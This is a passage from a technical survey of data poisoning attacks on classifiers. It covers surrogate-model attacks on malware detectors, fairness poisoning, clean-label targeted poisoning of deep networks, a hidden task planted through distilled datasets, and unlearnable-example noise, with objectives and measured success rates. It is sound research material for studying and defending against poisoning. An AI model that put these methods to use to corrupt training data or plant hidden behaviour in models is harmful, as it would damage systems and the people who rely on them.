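Hiding features lowered the attack's success rate the most. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 50% for an attacker who knew everything. Yet the attackers with partial knowledge of the features succeeded more often on their surrogates than the fully informed attacker did. For the attacker who knew 20% of the features, only about one in 26 of the attacks that worked on the surrogate also worked on the target.

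An invented example shows how this can happen. A linear detector adds up a score for each app and flags the app if the total is above 0. Suppose a malicious app gets 2 points from features the attacker knows and 3 from features they do not. The attacker's poison lowers the points from the known features from 2 to −1. A surrogate that has only those features now gives the app a score of −1, so the attack seems to have worked. The real detector still adds the other 3 points, gets a total of 2 and flags the app.

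Suciu and colleagues measured how much of its general performance a classifier kept after poisoning, which gives some idea of whether an attacker could notice that a surrogate is unreliable. The surrogate trained on a hundredth as many apps kept only 67%, while the real detector kept 99%. A careful attacker would see from such a large drop that the surrogate was too easy to influence. But the surrogates with missing features kept 99%, as the target did, so the attacker would have seen no sign of a problem in this measure.

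Poor surrogates can also make an attacker too cautious. With the wrong SVM settings, actual success was 35% but potential success was 48%, almost as high as with full knowledge. The surrogate was harder to fool than the real detector, so the attacker held back attacks that would have succeeded. If an attacker loses little by launching an attack, potential success is the better measure of the threat. By that measure, not knowing the settings hardly mattered, but potential success with missing features was still only 5–13%.

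The rows with limited leverage also show the effect of combining two handicaps. Having only a tenth of the apps reduced the attacker's success rate from 50% to 27%, and limited leverage alone reduced it from 50% to 32%. If the two handicaps acted independently, an attacker with both would succeed about 17% of the time (50% × 0.54 × 0.64). The measured rate was 16%. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that attackers who lack several things at once may do much worse than experiments that withhold one at a time indicate.

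### The same cuts on an image network

The image network was much less affected:

| What the attacker had | Perceived | Actual | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 78 | 70 | 74 |
| Images with a narrow border cut off | 84 | 71 | 74 |
| Images with a wide border cut off | 87 | 63 | 67 |
| A network with one layer fewer | 83 | 65 | 68 |
| A network with narrower layers | 75 | 67 | 72 |
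| 70% of the training images | 73 | 68 | 76 |
| 80% of the training images, topped up to 45,000 | 82 | 69 | 74 |
| 80% of the training images, topped up to 50,000 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Only part of each image changeable (three settings) | 80–83 | 70–78 | 72–79 |

Each row covers only 100 attacks, so differences of a few points may be chance. Perceived and actual success differed even for the fully informed attacker, because the software processed the images in an order that varied between training runs. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the attacker with 50,000 images did worse than the one with 45,000 because more of the images used to build the poison were missing from the target's own data. That is possible, but a seven-point difference is not strong evidence for it.

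In the rows with cropped images, the labels "39%" and "66%" almost certainly give the share of pixels that the attacker could still see, although Suciu and colleagues describe them as the share hidden. Cutting six pixels from every side of a 32×32 image leaves 39% of it, and cutting three leaves 66%. On this reading, the attacker who saw less of each image did worse, as one would expect.

Hiding pixels weakened the attack so little because the border of a photograph usually contains background, and the remaining pixels still show most of the object. Suciu and colleagues give a similar explanation. A detector's hidden features, however, may carry information that the visible ones do not, such as an app's reputation. Secrecy therefore protects a system only if the attacker cannot infer roughly the same information from what they can see.

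The same kind of cropping reduced the success of an evasion attack on a network that recognised handwritten digits from 80% to 3% and 7%. It is surprising that the poisoning attack withstood cropping better, because evasion attacks often transfer more easily. But the two attacks used different images and methods, so the comparison does not show that poisoning generally tolerates missing features better.

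### How much depends on leverage

Suciu and colleagues also attacked two smaller systems, with full knowledge of both. Against the predictor of exploited vulnerabilities, StingRay succeeded only 6% of the time, because the attacker could not change the features from the databases. The other system used a random forest to predict which organisations would suffer a data breach, partly from public blacklists of misbehaving computers. The attack worked 63% of the time when the attacker had more control over the blacklist features and 5% when they had less.

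Perfect knowledge therefore does little for an attacker who cannot act on it. Suciu and colleagues recommend that defenders take features from several unrelated sources, so that nobody can influence all of them. This seems safer than keeping features secret, because attackers may find substitutes for a secret feature or change it unknowingly, but they cannot change a feature from a source they do not control, even if they know about it.

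### Poisoning the fairness of a classifier

Surrogates can also serve attackers who want neither to ruin a classifier's accuracy nor to change its output on one input. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied an attacker who wants the classifier to disadvantage a group of people while staying fairly accurate. They based the attack on a standard measure called disparate impact:

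$$D=\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid \text{unprivileged group})}{P(\hat Y=1\mid \text{privileged group})}$$

Here $\hat Y=1$ means the classifier predicts the favourable outcome. If 30% of the unprivileged group and 50% of the privileged group receive it, $D$ is 0.6. As a rule of thumb, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats values below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

The attacker solves the same two-level problem as before, but changes the labels in the validation set. They label everyone in the unprivileged group as deserving the favourable outcome and everyone in the privileged group as not deserving it, then look for poison that maximises the error on these labels. This pushes the classifier to reject the unprivileged group and accept the privileged one.

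The attacker with limited knowledge had neither the target model nor its training data. They trained a logistic regression surrogate on their own sample from the same distribution and did not query the target. Solans and colleagues first tested this attack on ten artificial datasets of 2,000 people each, which differed in how far apart the two groups were. Both this attack and the one with full knowledge made the classifier less fair, with a moderate effect on accuracy, and both did more harm when the groups were further apart.

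They then used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Florida that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. With small amounts of poison, the surrogate attack again made predictions less fair. Once poison exceeded about 20% of the data, the surrogate attack's results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell sharply, which would make the attack easier to notice. The attack with full knowledge stayed stable. Missing knowledge made the attack harder to control, which matters more to an attacker trying to stay hidden than to one who only wants to cause errors.

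The poison also worked on some models unlike the surrogate. It strongly affected naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and SVMs with straight and curved boundaries. It had less effect on decision trees and on random forests, which had also resisted poison in the digit experiments by Demontis and colleagues.

Solans and colleagues averaged only five runs in this last test and plotted the results rather than tabulating them, so the results are better evidence of a pattern than of its size. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a later attack on fairness that also uses a surrogate and outperformed existing methods on four types of model. The paper leaves the effect of a mismatch between surrogate and target to future work.

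### Which missing knowledge cost the most

Attacks in these studies weakened most when features were hidden from the attacker. Against the malware detector, an attacker who lacked 40% of the features lost about three-quarters of their success, while one who lacked 90% of the training apps lost a little under half. But hiding a third of the pixels hardly weakened the attack on the image network, so the effect depends on whether the hidden features carry information that the visible ones don't.

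Not knowing the algorithm weakened the attack only slightly when the surrogate and the target were both linear. The substitute algorithms in the malware experiment were a linear SVM with different settings and another linear model, so the experiment did not test an attacker who mistakes a neural network for a linear model or the reverse. Experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that such a mistake would weaken the attack much more, especially when the surrogate is a neural network.

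The results for missing training data seem to conflict, since Xiao and colleagues found that it barely weakened the attack and Suciu and colleagues found a large loss. In Xiao and colleagues' PDF experiment, the surrogate dataset was as large as the target's own, while the attacker with the largest loss in Suciu and colleagues' malware experiment had a tenth as many apps as the target. Some loss remained even when the attacker had 43,865 other apps, about half as many as the target. The attacks also had different goals, since the PDF attack was meant to lower accuracy overall, which requires knowing roughly where the classes lie, and the malware attack was meant to change the decision on one app. That requires knowing what the target learns from the few apps most like it, and Suciu and colleagues found that their poison depended heavily on these neighbours.

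The studies cannot be combined into one ranking because they measured different things. Xiao and Muñoz-González measured error over all test examples, Suciu counted successful attacks on chosen examples, and Solans measured gaps between groups. The amount of poison also ranged from at most 0.5% of the training data to 20% or more, and some attackers could assign false labels while StingRay's could not. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable, but even there we cannot tell whether hiding 40% of the features withholds more or less knowledge from the attacker than hiding 90% of the apps.

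All the surrogate data in these experiments came from the same distribution as the target's data. Recent work has seldom varied that distribution or withheld features. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which tested logistic regression, linear SVMs and random forests, still lists partial attacker knowledge as a subject for future research.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), the attacker had only 10% of the target's original training files. For Windows programs, the attacker could also change only 17 of the 2,381 features without breaking the file. The target had a second model, which looked for files unlike the training data and sent the most unusual ones to a human analyst, so a malicious file had to get past both models. Some attacks that worked on the classifier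 worked poorly on this second model. An attacker with a good surrogate of the classifier can therefore still fail because the surrogate leaves out another part of the system.

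## Experiments on deep networks: making one chosen example misclassified

Training a deep network twice on the same data usually gives two different networks, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, whereas training a linear SVM twice gives the same boundary. So even an attacker who knows the data, the features and the algorithm cannot know the target's final parameters. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) trained 300 networks on one set of poisoned images, varying only the random choices, and about half misclassified the photograph the attacker had chosen.

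The two-level problem is also impractical to solve exactly for deep networks, because the poison's effect passes through every training step, and Huang and colleagues' experiments had roughly 100,000 steps. Engstrom and colleagues have since calculated gradients through whole training runs, but between 2018 and 2020 researchers replaced the problem with easier ones. Each replacement relied on a different guess about what separately trained networks have in common.

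Five methods from those years try to make a network give one chosen test image a chosen wrong label, such as "ship" for a particular photograph of a frog. The attacker alters a few training images of ships so slightly that a person would still call them ships. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning, because it works even if someone else labels the training images correctly. The attack succeeds only if the trained network labels the frog as a ship, and a different wrong label, such as "truck", counts as a failure. Accuracy on other images hardly changes.

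### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

Cinà and colleagues distinguish two ways a victim may use data from strangers. The victim can train from scratch, starting with random parameters and using the data to set all of them. The victim can also fine-tune, which means downloading a network that someone else trained on a large dataset and adapting it to a new task with a smaller one.

The form of fine-tuning that takes the least compute freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer learns to separate the classes with straight boundaries. Other victims train all the layers, starting from the downloaded values.

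Fine-tuning makes the attacker's job easier. If the victim starts from a popular public network, the attacker can download the same network. If the victim also keeps its layers frozen, the attacker has to predict only how a linear classifier will behave.

### Colliding with the target in one network

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, began with an attacker who knows the victim's pretrained network. Their method, feature collision, starts from a base image $b$ that already has the label the attacker wants. It then searches for an image $x$ that minimises

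$$\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

Here $t$ is the target image and $f$ gives an image's representation. The first term moves the poison's representation toward the target's, the second keeps the poison looking like $b$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary must move to put the poison on the side that matches its label. The target has almost the same representation, so it usually ends up on that side too.

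With the earlier layers frozen, a single poison image made a dog-versus-fish classifier mislabel the target in all 1,099 trials. The conditions favoured the attack because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison.

The method failed when all the layers could change. Shafahi and colleagues tried a single poison image on a small network they had pretrained on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training photographs in ten classes), and the chosen example was not misclassified. The collision depended on a flaw in the early layers, which gave two very different images the same representation. Retraining on the poison corrected the flaw, and their representations moved apart again.

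Shafahi and colleagues got around this problem by blending a faint copy of the target image into each of 50 poison images. About 60% of their attacks then made the network label a bird as a dog. The attacker knew the pretrained parameters in all these tests, so the results are not evidence that the attack transfers to an unseen architecture.

### Surrounding the target in several networks

Each network represents images in its own way, so two images that collide in one network may be far apart in another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried to make the poison collide with the target in several surrogates at once. With so many constraints, the search often made the poison visibly resemble the target, and the collisions still did not transfer reliably.

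Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, requires only that the poison images' representations surround the target's. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of several points is the same weighted average of their scores. Suppose two poison images score 1 and 3, where any positive score means "ship". A target whose representation lies halfway between theirs must score 2, so it is also classified as a ship. Zhu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier that labels the poisons as ships will also label the target as a ship if and only if the poisons enclose the target in this way.

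For $m$ surrogates and $k$ poison images $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert f_i(t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}f_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(t)\rVert^2}$$

The weights $c_{ij}$ are at least zero and add up to 1 within each surrogate, and a limit on how much any pixel may change keeps the poison inconspicuous. Dividing by the size of the target's representation stops one surrogate from dominating the sum. The proof guarantees success only in networks where the poisons surround the target. The attacker can arrange this in the surrogates but not in the victim's network.

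Zhu and colleagues pretrained the victims' networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. The victims then fine-tuned on 500 other images, including five poisoned ship images, and the attacker tried to make them classify each of 50 frog images as a ship. The attacker used 18 surrogates covering six architectures. Six of the eight victims used these same architectures with new random initializations, and the other two used architectures that the attacker had not used.

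When all but the last layer of each victim model was frozen, feature collision succeeded at most half the time on every victim, even with all 18 surrogates. The polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most victims.

When the victims fine-tuned every layer, enclosing the target only in the final representation almost never worked. It failed completely on ResNet-50, one of the surrogate architectures, and did best on ResNet-18, which was not among them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that networks with more capacity can better separate the poison from the target when all their layers are trainable. Enclosing the target at several depths of each surrogate raised success above 60% on every surrogate architecture, but it still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which differs more from the surrogates.

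### Moving the target to the centre

The polytope objective stops improving once the target is just inside the polytope formed by the poisons, so a small difference in the victim's network can put the target outside. For example, on a line with poisons at 0 and 10, a shift of 1 can move a target at 0.5 outside, while a target at 5 would stay inside after a shift of 4.

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) therefore fixed every weight at $1/k$, which pulls the target towards the average of the poison images. With frozen layers and slightly different settings, this attack succeeded 7 to 8 percentage points more often than the original. When victims fine-tuned every layer, the gain was 18 points, and it rose to 27 when the attacker also averaged each poison's representation over three random variants of every surrogate. On three of the four unseen architectures, these two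 gains were about 18 and 24 points, but GoogLeNet remained difficult to attack.

Fixing the weights also removes most of the computation. With frozen layers, making five poison images took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. To check that the improvement came from centring the target, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. The attack generally did better when the weights were more even, especially on unseen architectures.

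In these tests, the surrogates had learned from the same images as the victim's pretrained network. When Aghakhani and colleagues pretrained the surrogates and the victims' networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, success fell to 20–25% for both polytope attacks, and centring the target no longer helped. The lack of shared images may not explain the whole drop, because the victims' networks had also learned from fewer images than before. An attacker whose images came from a different collection might do worse.

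The attack's success also depended on the victim's fine-tuning images. It failed mostly when some of the victim's clean frogs had representations close to the target's. Making larger changes to the poison images did not solve this problem, but using more of them helped. The success rate was 28% with three poison images and 58% with ten.

An attacker may also not know which photograph of the target the network will see. Aghakhani and colleagues addressed this by averaging over several photographs. With layers again frozen, using five views of a car instead of one raised success on unseen views by 16 points, to about 50%, without adding poison. Later independent tests that allowed the attacker only one surrogate found much lower success on unseen networks.

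### Why several surrogates should help

An ensemble of surrogates approximates the average in the 2013 formula for partial knowledge. The attacker does not need to know the formula's probabilities for random starts and orderings, because they can draw new starts and orderings in the same way as the victim will. They cannot sample the victim's choice of architecture this way.

An invented example shows how much averaging can gain. Suppose every network's attack gradient has a part of length 1 that all networks share and a part of length 2 peculiar to that network, with all these parts at right angles to one another. An attacker who averages the gradients of $k$ surrogates shrinks the peculiar part to $2/\sqrt{k}$. For a small step, the share of the best possible average gain over many targets is then

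$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/k}}$$

This is 45% with one surrogate, 71% with four, 93% with 24 and 98% with 100. The first few surrogates help most.

The calculation depends on each surrogate's peculiarities being unrelated to those of the others. If every surrogate is a ResNet, the attacker's average keeps whatever is peculiar to ResNets, no matter how many surrogates are used.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation, and storing them takes memory. Zhu and colleagues therefore also used dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units, to make each surrogate behave slightly differently at every step of the search. Aghakhani and colleagues used dropout to produce the three random variants they averaged.

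### Poison for networks that do not exist yet

A victim who trains from scratch has no finished representation for the poison to exploit. Huang and colleagues instead looked for poison that would nudge a network towards the wrong answer at any stage of training. Starting from a partly trained surrogate with parameters $w_0$, their method simulates two training steps on data that include the poison:

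$$w_1=w_0-\alpha\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_0),\qquad w_2=w_1-\alpha\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_1)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker then adjusts the poison to reduce $\ell(w_2)$, which is low when the network gives the target image the wrong label.

Each pair of steps has a small effect, but the victim's training repeats such steps thousands of times. The attacker averages $\ell(w_2)$ over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from untrained to trained for 23 passes through the data. After each change to the poison, every surrogate trains for one more pass, and any surrogate that reaches the last stage starts again from new random parameters.

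Huang and colleagues measured how much each part contributed:

- **Number of surrogates.** Poison from a single surrogate was ineffective because it fitted that network at that moment. Success rose with more surrogates and levelled off at around 24. Adding surrogates adds both random starts and training stages, so the test does not separate the two.
- **New random starts.** Success was 60% when surrogates restarted from new parameters and 51% when they returned to their old ones. With about 100 victims, some of this gap could be chance.
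- **Steps ahead.** Looking one step ahead was not enough, but anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well.

For the main tests, Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, with small changes to brightness and colour. They used ten target images for each pair of classes and trained six victim models from scratch for each target. Between 40% and 90% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the architecture and the classes, while feature collision never succeeded. Success varied a lot between target images of the same class, so ten targets give only a rough estimate.

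In these tests the surrogates had the same architecture as the victim. Huang and colleagues then made poison on each of three architectures and tested it on the other two. Poison from ResNet-20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on both a plain six-layer network and VGG13, an older and simpler design. Poison from VGG13 did much worse on ResNet-20. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because VGG13 lacked batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. That explanation remains a guess because they tested only three architectures, but an attacker cannot assume that poison transfers equally well in both directions.

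The poison also worked when the attacker did not know how much of it the victim would collect. A random 500 of 5,000 poison images worked better than 500 that the attacker had optimised as a set.

### Matching gradients

MetaPoison needed computation equal to about 8,900 passes through the training data. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) found an objective that takes less computation and needs only one trained surrogate. If the attacker could put the target image into the training data with the wrong label, the network would learn that label. Their attack uses correctly labelled poison images to push the parameters in the same direction as that mislabelled image would.

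Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the training loss on the mislabelled target, and $g_p$ the summed gradient on the poison images with their true labels. The attacker minimises

$$1-\frac{g_t^{\top}g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

This cosine compares two gradients from the same surrogate that describe how its parameters would move, whereas the gradient alignment $R$ of Demontis and colleagues compares the attack gradients of two models.

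A small training step along $-g_p$ changes the loss on the mislabelled target by an amount proportional to $-g_t^{\top}g_p$, so a positive cosine makes the wrong label more likely. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the whole training gradient keeps a positive cosine with $g_t$, and the steps are small enough, training will approach a point where the slope of that loss is zero, though the loss there may not be low. The attacker matches the gradients only at the finished surrogate's parameters, and relies on the match carrying over to all the parameters that the victim's network passes through. It did carry over in one measured example, where the cosine stayed positive in the poisoned run but turned negative in a clean one.

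Geiping and colleagues compared the objectives on victims that trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attacker poisoned 1% of the images and could change each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 43%, the bullseye objective 4% and feature collision 1%.

Methods built for fine-tuning sometimes also work against networks trained from scratch. On a six-layer network, with the permitted change doubled, the bullseye objective succeeded 79% of the time and feature collision 53%.

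Victims commonly crop and flip their training images at random, which adds to the attacker's uncertainty. Poison that always succeeded against victims who did not do this succeeded only 33% of the time against those who did. As with random starts, the attacker could sample this uncertainty directly, and applying similar random changes while optimising the poison brought success back up to 91%.

Architecture was harder to deal with. In a stricter test on 100 targets, with pixel changes of at most 8, Geiping and colleagues varied the surrogates and measured success, in per cent, on three architectures:

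| Poison made against | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
| Two networks of each architecture | 49 | 38 | 35 |

Adding three more ResNet-18s to the ensemble improved the attack on ResNet-18 but not on VGG11, as one would expect if averaging removes only the differences between surrogates. Adding VGG11 raised success against it to 35%, but VGG11 was then no longer unseen. Testing whether variety helps against an unknown architecture would require a mixed ensemble that excludes the victim's architecture. The polytope experiments excluded some architectures, but the victims in those experiments fine-tuned pretrained models.

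The reduced computation made it possible to attack ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Poisoning it took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. The surrogate was a public pretrained network, so the attacker did not have to train one. With 0.05% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, though the test covered only ten targets, with one victim network for each.

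Geiping and colleagues also trained the surrogate on a random half of ImageNet and the victim on another random half, which contained only part of the poison. Four of five attacks worked. When each model was trained on 30% of the data, three of five worked. The counts are small, but they suggest that the attacker does not need the victim's exact training set if both samples come from the same collection.

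Attacking several images at once was much harder. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate fell from 90% on a single target to 65% on each of two targets and 36% on each of four.

### A hidden task in a distilled dataset

In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much higher transfer for a more recent attack, but in a different setting. Dataset distillation compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic images that train a network nearly as well. The victim downloads such a set from a stranger and uses it to fine-tune a pretrained network, which the attacker wants to perform a second, hidden task as well. In the main example, the victim wants to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, and the attacker wants the network to recognise handwritten digits too, with each digit corresponding to one of the ten photograph classes.

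The attacker first blends photographs with digits. The blended images look like the photographs, but a separate pretrained network represents them much as it represents the digits. The attacker then cuts out the most recognisable patches and joins four of them into each synthetic image. Finally, the attacker adjusts these images until training on them moves a surrogate's parameters along nearly the same path as training on the full blended set. Like MetaPoison, this step uses the surrogate throughout its training, not only once it is finished.

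With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and 50 synthetic images per class, Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on both tasks:

| Victim's architecture | Photographs | Hidden digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.8% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.7% | 97.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 63.9% | 95.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.4% | 97.1% |

The hidden task worked almost as well on three other architectures as on the surrogate's. Shi and colleagues argue that any network good enough to learn the photographs will also learn the hidden content.

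These percentages are not directly comparable with the success rates of the earlier attacks. They measure the share of digits that the network recognised, and guessing would get about 10% right. The earlier attacks had to make the network give one particular photograph a label that its clean training data contradicted. The attacker here also supplies the whole distilled dataset, whereas Huang and Geiping's attackers altered at most 1% of the images in their main tests. Digits are also easy to recognise. When the two tasks had 100 classes each, accuracy on the hidden task was much lower, though still above 64%.

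Shi and colleagues also let the victim add real, clean images to the data. Accuracy on the hidden task fell only slightly when clean images made up no more than half of the data, but it dropped sharply once they exceeded 70%. The highest share tested was 90%, whereas a victim of ordinary poisoning typically has at least 99% clean data.

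## Experiments on deep networks: lowering accuracy overall

Researchers use "availability attack" for two very different ways of lowering a deep network's accuracy. In one, the attacker adds a small amount of poison to a clean dataset. In the other, the attacker slightly alters all or most of the training examples, leaving the victim little or no clean data. The first has typically lowered accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, and few experiments have tried it with a surrogate. The second can lower accuracy to the level of random guessing, and its poison often works on architectures the attacker never used.

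### Adding a little poison to clean data

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds by training. They train a second network to turn ordinary training images into poisoned ones while keeping the correct labels, so they can produce thousands at once instead of optimising them one after another. In each round, this network takes one step along the attack gradient, which accounts for how the learner's parameters will shift. The learner then takes 20 training steps on the clean and poisoned images together.

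The attacker knew the training data, the architecture and the training procedure. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the new attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 95.0% to 89.4%. MetaPoison, adapted to the same goal, lowered it by about 2 points, and wrong labels on the same number of images lowered it by 0.2. On the full MNIST set, the 2017 method of Muñoz-González and colleagues took 2,153 hours of computation and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 points. The new attack took 75 hours and lowered it by 1.11 points.

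Small training sets may have made the older attacks look stronger than they are. When Lu and colleagues kept the poison at 3% and enlarged the training set, two of those attacks did less and less damage.

They also tested transfer between three MNIST classifiers. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Poison made against | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
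|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Small network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison made on logistic regression or the small network did little to the other models, but poison made on the convolutional network harmed all three, the other two about as much as the direct attacks did. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poison made on a small network barely affected linear classifiers. The small network's results (middle row) are consistent with that finding, but the convolutional network's results (bottom row) show that it does not hold for every neural surrogate. Lu and colleagues do not explain why the convolutional network was the better source.

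This is thin evidence that a surrogate can stand in for the target. The test covered one easy dataset, the attacker trained the surrogate on the target's own data, and even the most successful transfer lowered the target's accuracy by only about 3 points. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10, where the direct attack had more effect.

### How much poison a bad model requires

A year later, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned the problem around. The attacker first picks bad parameters $\hat w$, found by directly corrupting a trained model, and then looks for poison that would make training settle there. Training can settle only where the gradients cancel:

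$$g_{\text{clean}}(\hat w)+\varepsilon\,g_{\text{poison}}(\hat w)=0$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average gradients of the training loss on the clean and poisoned examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of poison relative to the clean data. The attack, called gradient cancelling, adjusts the poison images to bring this sum as close to zero as it can.

For logistic regression with two classes, the equation implies a minimum amount of poison. Suppose the model $\hat w$ gives a poison point a score of $t$, positive if it classifies the point correctly. The product of $\hat w$ with that point's gradient is then $-t/(1+e^t)$, which never falls below about $-0.28$. Multiplying the whole equation by $\hat w$ therefore gives

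$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\hat w^{\top}g_{\text{clean}}(\hat w)}{0.28}$$

If the numerator is 0.14, the attacker needs at least half as much poison as clean data, however cleverly they design it. Neural networks have a similar minimum, though reaching it does not guarantee success. Linear regression with squared error has no such minimum, because a single extreme point can pull the fitted line anywhere.

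For the bad models that Lu and colleagues chose, the estimated minimum amount of poison needed to reach them was about 1 to 2.5 times the amount of clean data. An attacker with 3% poison could not reach those models but could still move the learner towards them. Gradient cancelling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 for the 2022 attack.

The minimum applies to one set of parameters, so it does not limit the damage in general. Halving all the weights of a logistic regression model makes it less confident without changing its predictions. On MNIST, this lowered the estimated minimum from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage from 3% poison rose from 23 points to 44. Even if a defender calculates that an attacker cannot produce one bad model, the attacker may still be able to produce another that makes the same mistakes.

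The largest figures also came from poison that could not pass for real images. When Lu and colleagues forced the MNIST poison's pixel values back into the normal range, the accuracy loss fell from 23 points to 11 for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, found a larger gap when the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. Poison amounting to 3% lowered the victim's accuracy by 29.5 points if the images could look like anything, but by 2.5 if they had to resemble ordinary photographs.

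In both papers, the attacker knew the architecture and the clean data. Gradient cancelling relies directly on this knowledge because the poison has to offset the target model's gradient at parameters derived from that model. The 2023 paper acknowledges that these assumptions may be unrealistic and includes no test with a surrogate architecture. The 2025 metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues depended on a modified training routine.

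### Altering every image

The second design began partly as a form of protection. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021; not the group behind MetaPoison) wanted to let people post photographs that look normal but are useless for training. The "attacker" here is the owner of the photographs, and the victim is whoever collects them without permission.

Their method adds faint noise $\delta_i$ to each image $x_i$ to make the training loss as *small* as possible:

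$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le 8/255}\;\mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i,\,w)$$

The noise may change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The method trains a surrogate for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's loss further, and repeats this until the surrogate makes almost no errors. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, so an image that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence has little effect on them. Huang and colleagues call the result error-minimising noise. They made one version with separate noise for each image and another with a single pattern for each class.

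They made the noise on a ResNet-18 and trained four architectures on the altered CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in per cent, where guessing would score 10:

| Victim's architecture | No noise | Noise for each image | Noise for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95 | 20 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | 94 | 19 | 13 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95 | 20 | 15 |
| VGG-11 | 91 | 29 | 17 |

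ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were at least as vulnerable to the noise as the surrogate's own architecture, and only VGG-11 was somewhat less vulnerable. The attacker also did not need the victim's images to make the noise. Class patterns made on ImageNet and added to images in the most similar CIFAR-10 classes reduced the accuracy of three architectures to about 10%.

Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, took the opposite approach and used noise that *maximises* the loss of a trained surrogate with fixed parameters. An attacker would make images for evasion in the same way, but here the altered images go into the training set with their correct labels. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on their main poison reached 6.25% accuracy. That is worse than guessing, so the network must have learned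 something systematically wrong. The noise probably gives a photograph of a dog the features the surrogate associates with, say, cats, and the victim learns to label those features "dog".

Huang and colleagues had reported that error-maximising noise did not work when they made it separately for each image. They searched for the noise in 20 steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 for their main poison and pushed images towards chosen wrong classes. These differences may explain why the second poison worked. Later tests have confirmed that this stronger version works.

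### An easy shortcut

The success of such noise is usually explained by the easy shortcut it gives the network. Suppose every training photograph of a dog carries one faint pattern and every photograph of a cat another. Telling the patterns apart is easier than learning what dogs and cats look like, so the network relies on them and learns little else. It then does poorly on clean test photographs, which have no pattern. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) summarises earlier work showing that the noise in most attacks on supervised learning is linearly separable, so a straight boundary can sort the noise by class without the photographs.

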